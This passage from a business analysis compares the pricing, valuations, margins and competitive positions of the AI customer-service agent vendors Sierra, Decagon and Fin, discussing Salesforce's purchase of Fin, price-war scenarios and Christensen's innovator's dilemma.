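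Sierra says it charges for outcomes, such as a settled problem, a paid insurance claim or a subscriber who decides to stay, rather than for usage. Sacra's *Sierra's Per-Resolved Conversation Pricing* describes some contracts that charge per conversation and others that charge per resolution. Sacra's *Decagon per-resolution outcome pricing* puts the price of a resolution at about $1.50, 50% more than Fin's.

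### Decagon

Jesse Zhang and Ashwin Sreenivas started Decagon, whose agents also work by chat, email and phone. Its customers include Avis, Hertz and Deutsche Telekom. Customers can pay for each conversation, whether or not the agent resolves the issue, or pay a higher fee for each resolution. Sacra's *Decagon* reports that more of them choose to pay per conversation.

Decagon publishes no price list. *Decagon AI Review 2026* (Díaz, 2026) cites a median contract of $432,750 a year and a minimum of $105,000, using data from Vendr, a firm that tracks what businesses pay for software. Díaz works for a competitor, Aissist, but the Vendr figures fit the rest of the evidence. An average Fin customer, with 170 resolutions a week at 99 cents each, pays about $8,750 a year, roughly one-fiftieth of the median Decagon contract.

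Decagon charges around $50,000 a year plus 99 cents per conversation, according to outside estimates that Díaz collected. If the agent resolves 70% of requests, a business with 3,000 conversations a month pays $3.40 per resolution, and one with 50,000 pays $1.53. Small businesses have little reason to buy on those terms.

Decagon raised $250 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4.5 billion, three times its June 2025 valuation. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue grew from $35 million in October 2025 to $100 million in July 2026.

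In October, Business Insider reported that Decagon had hired an investment bank and held early talks with possible buyers, including ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT departments. ServiceNow denied any interest the same day, according to PYMNTS's *ServiceNow Denies Reports of Takeover Interest in AI Agent Startup Decagon* (2026). 何 (2026), in *AI Agent 新創 Decagon 傳洽談出售，ServiceNow 考慮出手*, repeats the Business Insider report and adds that Decagon may raise more money instead. A sale would not necessarily mean Decagon is in trouble, because buyers have recently paid well above the last valuations of fast-growing AI companies.

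| | Sierra | Decagon | Fin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring revenue | over $400 million (November 2026) | about $100 million (July 2026, estimate) | nearly $100 million, agent only (March 2026) |
| Latest valuation or price | $30 billion (November 2026) | $4.5 billion (January 2026) | $3.6 billion (sale agreed June 2026) |
| Typical customer | Large company | Large company | Small or mid-sized business |
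| Usual fee | about $1.50 per resolution (estimate) | about $0.99 per conversation plus a yearly fee (estimate) | $0.99 per resolution |

### What the valuations assume

Sierra's valuation is 75 times its annual recurring revenue. Salesforce paid about 36 times what Fin's agent was earning in March, and the price included a help desk with its own subscriptions.

The two prices are not quite comparable. Salesforce bought all of Fin, while Sierra's new investors are buying less than 6% of the company, and the $30 billion figure is accurate only if every other share is worth as much as theirs. Start-up investors usually have the right to be repaid first if the company is sold for a low price, which makes their shares worth more than an employee's.

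Even so, Sierra's investors are expecting a lot of growth. At ten times gross profit and a 55% gross margin, a $30 billion valuation would require about $5.5 billion in revenue, nearly 14 times Sierra's present ARR. Reaching that would take almost four years if revenue doubled every year, and the investors would then only have broken even. Sierra has recently grown faster than that, but it will have to keep winning very large customers while established vendors cut their prices.

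### What margins AI companies report

Neither Sierra nor Decagon publishes its gross margin, but the costs given earlier allow a rough estimate for a phone agent. If a five-minute call costs 25 cents for the voice model and 10 cents for everything else, and the agent resolves 65% of calls, each resolution costs 54 cents. At a price of $1.50 per resolution, the gross margin is 64%.

Staff costs could reduce gross margins more than token costs do. If an engineer who costs $200,000 a year worked full-time for a customer with Decagon's median contract, that cost would equal 46% of the revenue from the customer. If the engineer spent a quarter of their time on the customer, it would equal 12%.

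Decagon has also moved most of its work off expensive models. Zhang (2026), in *Everyone is wrong about open source AI in the enterprise*, reports that about 90% of its workloads run on open models that Decagon has trained further. Zhang says that the reason was speed, since nobody will use an agent that takes eight seconds per turn, and that the savings were secondary. In Fin's tests with live customers, however, slower answers led to more resolutions. Phone calls probably explain the difference, because eight seconds of silence on a call sounds like a dropped line. Together AI, which supplies Decagon with computing, says smaller models made it affordable to run voice agents around the clock.

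Surveys cover more companies. KeyBanc, whose bankers advise software companies, published its yearly benchmark on 13 November 2026. EconoTimes gives these medians for 2025.

| | AI is the main product | AI added to broader software |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in ARR | 34% | 22% |
| EBITDA margin | −12% | −1% |
| ARR per employee | $117,000 | $201,000 |

These are EBITDA margins (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), not gross margins. The AI-first companies' low revenue per employee suggests that much of the gap comes from hiring ahead of growth rather than from inference. Investors often compare software companies by adding growth to profit margin, which gives 22 for the first group and 21 for the second. On that measure, the AI-first companies' faster growth roughly offset their lower margins.

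EconoTimes does not give the number or size of the companies surveyed, and small companies tend to grow faster and lose more regardless of what they sell. The established group is also a poor stand-in for Salesforce, which has an operating margin above 20%. Sierra grew about twelve times as fast in 2025 as the median AI-first company, so the benchmark is of little use for judging the most successful rivals.

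KeyBanc reports a median gross margin of 66% among companies that spent more than 5% of revenue on AI and 78% among those that spent less than 2%. This fits with ICONIQ's projection of a 53% gross margin for AI products alone in 2026. If a company earns 12% of its revenue from AI at a 53% margin and the rest at 80%, its overall gross margin is about 77%.

Costs are hard to control at many of these companies. Of KeyBanc's respondents, 44% had overspent their AI budget for the year so far, most often because they used more tokens than expected. Companies that charged separately for AI grew 27%, compared with 17% for those that did not, but had not yet kept more revenue from existing customers.

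### Records, customers and speed

Sierra's agents have to work inside Salesforce and other companies' billing and order systems, so access fees could reduce its gross margin. If one of those systems charged Sierra the 12 cents per request from the earlier shop example, the fee would take about 12 points off its margin at $1.50 per resolution and a 65% resolution rate. Sierra could afford that, but a vendor charging 50 cents per resolution would lose about 37 points at the same resolution rate.

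AI-native rivals also collect conversations they can use to train models. In March 2026, when Fin introduced Apex, McCabe wrote that competitors were only starting to hire the people they would need and that Fin probably had at least a year's lead. Four months later, Zhang reported that most of Decagon's work ran on its own versions of open models. Fin's lead looks shorter than McCabe thought, although Apex does the hardest job, writing the answers, and Zhang does not say how much of that job Decagon's models do.

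Existing customers help established vendors less than one might expect. Decagon signed more than 100 large businesses in 2025. It says 53% of its customers replaced older systems and another 14% chose it over building an agent themselves. The older systems include phone menus, ticketing tools and established vendors' agents. Decagon does not say how many were agents, and a phone menu is much easier to replace than Agentforce.

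Regulated businesses have also bought from start-ups. Sierra lists 16 customers founded before 1900, including several banks. Buyers still worry about what happens to a young supplier. Vendr's reports on Decagon, quoted by Díaz, mention customers who negotiated terms for insolvency or the right to leave after the first year of a two-year contract. Fin, which began in 2011, has changed owners, so its age did not protect customers who chose it for its independence.

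AI-native rivals have a better case on speed. Sierra's *Year two in review* describes one of the world's largest healthcare companies going live seven weeks after the project began. Reviewers on the software review site G2 put Decagon's average time to go live at two months, though there were only 29 of them by October. Agentforce has required customers to design and build more for themselves, which is one reason Salesforce bought Fin. Quick installation also makes it easier for customers to leave, since a business that can install Sierra in seven weeks can probably replace it about as quickly if it keeps a copy of its procedures.

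Rising valuations help start-ups recruit. Sierra shares granted to an engineer in May had nearly doubled in paper value by November, while Salesforce shares granted at the start of the year had lost about a quarter of their value. Private shares are hard to sell, so start-ups sometimes arrange sales for their staff, as Decagon did for more than 300 employees in March. Salesforce can still hire by buying companies, as it did with Fin, whose staff now belong to Salesforce's AI research group.

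### Who wins when they compete

McCabe, whose company sells Fin, claimed in March that Fin's average win rate against Decagon, Sierra and others was "in the 70s". He did not say how many contests there were, how large the customers were, or whether the rate included buyers who tried Fin's agent but bought nothing.

Sierra's growth is hard to explain if Fin was beating it in most large contests. Sierra added about $250 million of ARR between January and October, more than twice the total that Fin's agent had reached by March. The two companies may seldom compete for the same customers, since Fin's average customer is much smaller than Sierra's. In that case, Fin could win most of the contests it enters while Sierra earns most of the revenue.

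A buyer can compare the two agents on its own requests by sending half to each for a month and counting a request as unresolved if the customer contacts the company again through any channel.

### Selling below cost

Venture capital lets a company sell at a loss for years. A venture fund expects most of its start-ups to return little, so it depends on a few that grow enormously. It would rather a promising company spend heavily to win a market than earn a small profit early.

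A hypothetical rival has $1.75 billion in the bank and delivers 250 million resolutions a year at a cost of 60 cents each. It spends another $475 million a year on engineers, sales and administration. The table shows what happens if it cuts its price from $1.50 to 50 cents per resolution, and then if its volume doubles and its cost per resolution halves.

| Per year | Price $1.50 | Price $0.50 | Price $0.50, twice the volume, half the unit cost |
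|---|---|---|---|
| Resolutions | 250 million | 250 million | 500 million |
| Revenue | $375 million | $125 million | $250 million |
| Cost of revenue | $150 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| **Gross profit** | $225 million | −$25 million | $100 million |
| Operating expenses | $475 million | $475 million | $475 million |
| **Operating loss** | $250 million | $500 million | $375 million |
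| **Years until the money runs out** | 7 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

Most of the harm from the price cut is the gross profit the rival gives up, because it loses only 10 cents on each resolution. Extra volume does not help until the cost of a resolution falls below its price. Even at a cost of 30 cents, the rival would need almost 2.4 billion resolutions a year to break even, more than nine times its starting volume.

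A rival that sells below cost has to cut its costs much further, raise its price, find new investors or sell itself before its money runs out. Fin escaped its early losses by making each attempt cheaper and raising its resolution rate. Raising the price works only if customers find it hard to leave, and a seven-week installation suggests that leaving may not be hard. New investors will fund growth as long as they believe the margins will come later, and selling below cost makes growth easier to show. A sale requires a buyer with enough money, and few software companies could afford Sierra at $30 billion.

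There is little sign that Sierra or Decagon is selling at a loss to win customers. Sierra's estimated price is higher than Fin's, and Decagon collects its fee even when the agent fails. HubSpot, a public company, charges the lowest price of any large vendor, at 50 cents per resolution. Large customers negotiate discounts in private, so some contracts may lose money, but the venture-funded companies seem to be spending more on sales staff and engineers than on subsidizing resolutions.

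Salesforce could afford a price war started by Sierra more easily than Sierra could. A loss of $500 million a year would be $125 million a quarter, about 5% of Salesforce's operating profit in the July quarter. But that loss would take 1.1 points off its operating margin, enough to cause an earnings shortfall almost as large as the one that disappointed investors in December. Salesforce forecasts its profits every quarter, and its shareholders can sell within seconds if it misses, while Sierra's investors mostly have to wait to sell.

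A price cut would also reduce Salesforce's revenue from agents it has already sold. If it charged two-thirds less across Agentforce's $1.5 billion of annual recurring revenue, it would lose $1 billion a year before winning any new customers. It can avoid some of that loss by including agents in its seat licences, where customers don't see a separate price. HubSpot has much less room to cut prices, since its operating profit in the first quarter of 2026 was only $28 million.

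ServiceNow's shares rose 5% two days after it denied wanting to buy Decagon, and the financial site 24/7 Wall St. linked the two events. Shareholders' relief at avoiding an expensive purchase may explain part of the rise. Most of it probably had another cause, since Salesforce's shares rose 4% the same day although Salesforce had no news of its own.

### The innovator's dilemma

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor, argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that good management can cause established companies to fail. His best-known example was the disk drive industry. Makers of large drives could have built smaller ones, but the profits looked poor and their best customers, who built mainframe computers, said small drives held too little. New companies sold small drives to makers of smaller computers instead, improved them every year, and eventually took the mainframe market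 as well.

The first version of Fin resolved perhaps a third of requests, so it was much worse than an employee but also much cheaper. A manager at a company that sold software by the seat would have compared a new product that lost money with seats that earned an 80% gross margin, and would reasonably have assigned the best engineers to the seat-based product. Sacra's *AI challengers avoid seat based transition* says that a company that switches from charging per seat to charging per resolution has to change how it forecasts revenue, packages products and handles renewals, which Decagon never had to do.

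Sierra's customers fit Christensen's theory less well. His newcomers began with buyers whom the established companies neglected, but Sierra began with large companies, which are Salesforce's best customers. Those customers wanted agents, and an established company can more easily respond to a threat when its best customers are asking for the new product. Salesforce had agents on sale by autumn 2024, and Agentforce's ARR is now nearly four times Sierra's, though part of that total comes from older or unrelated AI products.

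Intercom is a better test because it put its own seat revenue at risk when support teams were, according to Sacra's *Intercom's pay-per-resolution AI play*, already shrinking. It then built one of the best agents on the market. An established company can therefore escape the dilemma, at least if its growth has already slowed and a founder with enough authority is willing to take the risk.

Salesforce paid only $3.6 billion for Intercom, however, an eighth of what investors now say Sierra is worth. Some of that gap reflects Sierra's larger revenue and faster growth. The rest suggests that investors pay less for an agent when it is attached to a business that sells software by the seat, which is discouraging for other established vendors that hope copying Intercom will raise their share price.

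Established companies can also buy a newcomer, which has become common in customer service. Zendesk completed its purchase of Forethought, a maker of service agents, in March 2026, six months before Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin. Christensen advised giving the new business to a separate organisation small enough to care about small sales. Salesforce has kept Fin's lower price for now, even though Fin competes with its own Help Agent, priced at $2. If Salesforce later raised Fin's price to protect the Help Agent, it would make the mistake Christensen described.

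### Model suppliers as competitors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also sell customer service agents themselves. Google already offers software for building contact-centre agents, and so does Amazon.

A supplier's advantage is that it pays only the running cost of its own model. Suppose it earns a 50% gross margin on tokens, so that an attempt costing Decagon 20 cents costs the supplier 10 cents. At 99 cents per resolution and a 65% resolution rate, Decagon's gross margin would be 69% and the supplier's 84%. The supplier could match Decagon's margin while charging about half as much.

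But the model supplier would still have to connect the agent to each customer's records, write and test procedures, and answer for mistakes. It would also be competing with the agent companies that buy its models, and they might then switch to another supplier. In an early OpenAI case study, Decagon used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite customers' questions and GPT-4 for complex decisions, but it now runs most of its work on open models.

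McCabe thinks the suppliers also face an innovator's dilemma, because their models are more intelligent than customer service requires. To compete, they would have to build cheaper, specialised models, which would require test data from companies such as Fin, through partnerships or purchases. McCabe was selling a specialised model at the time, but Decagon's switch supports the argument.

Zhang expects other uses of AI to follow customer service slowly. Businesses begin with the strongest general model because they do not yet know what the work requires, and move to a smaller one once they do. So many new uses have started recently that open models' share of what large businesses spend on language models fell from 19% to 11% in a year. Sales and marketing agents are newer than service agents, and vendors have less data on which of their answers work, so Salesforce and HubSpot will probably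 keep paying the suppliers' prices for them longer than for service agents.
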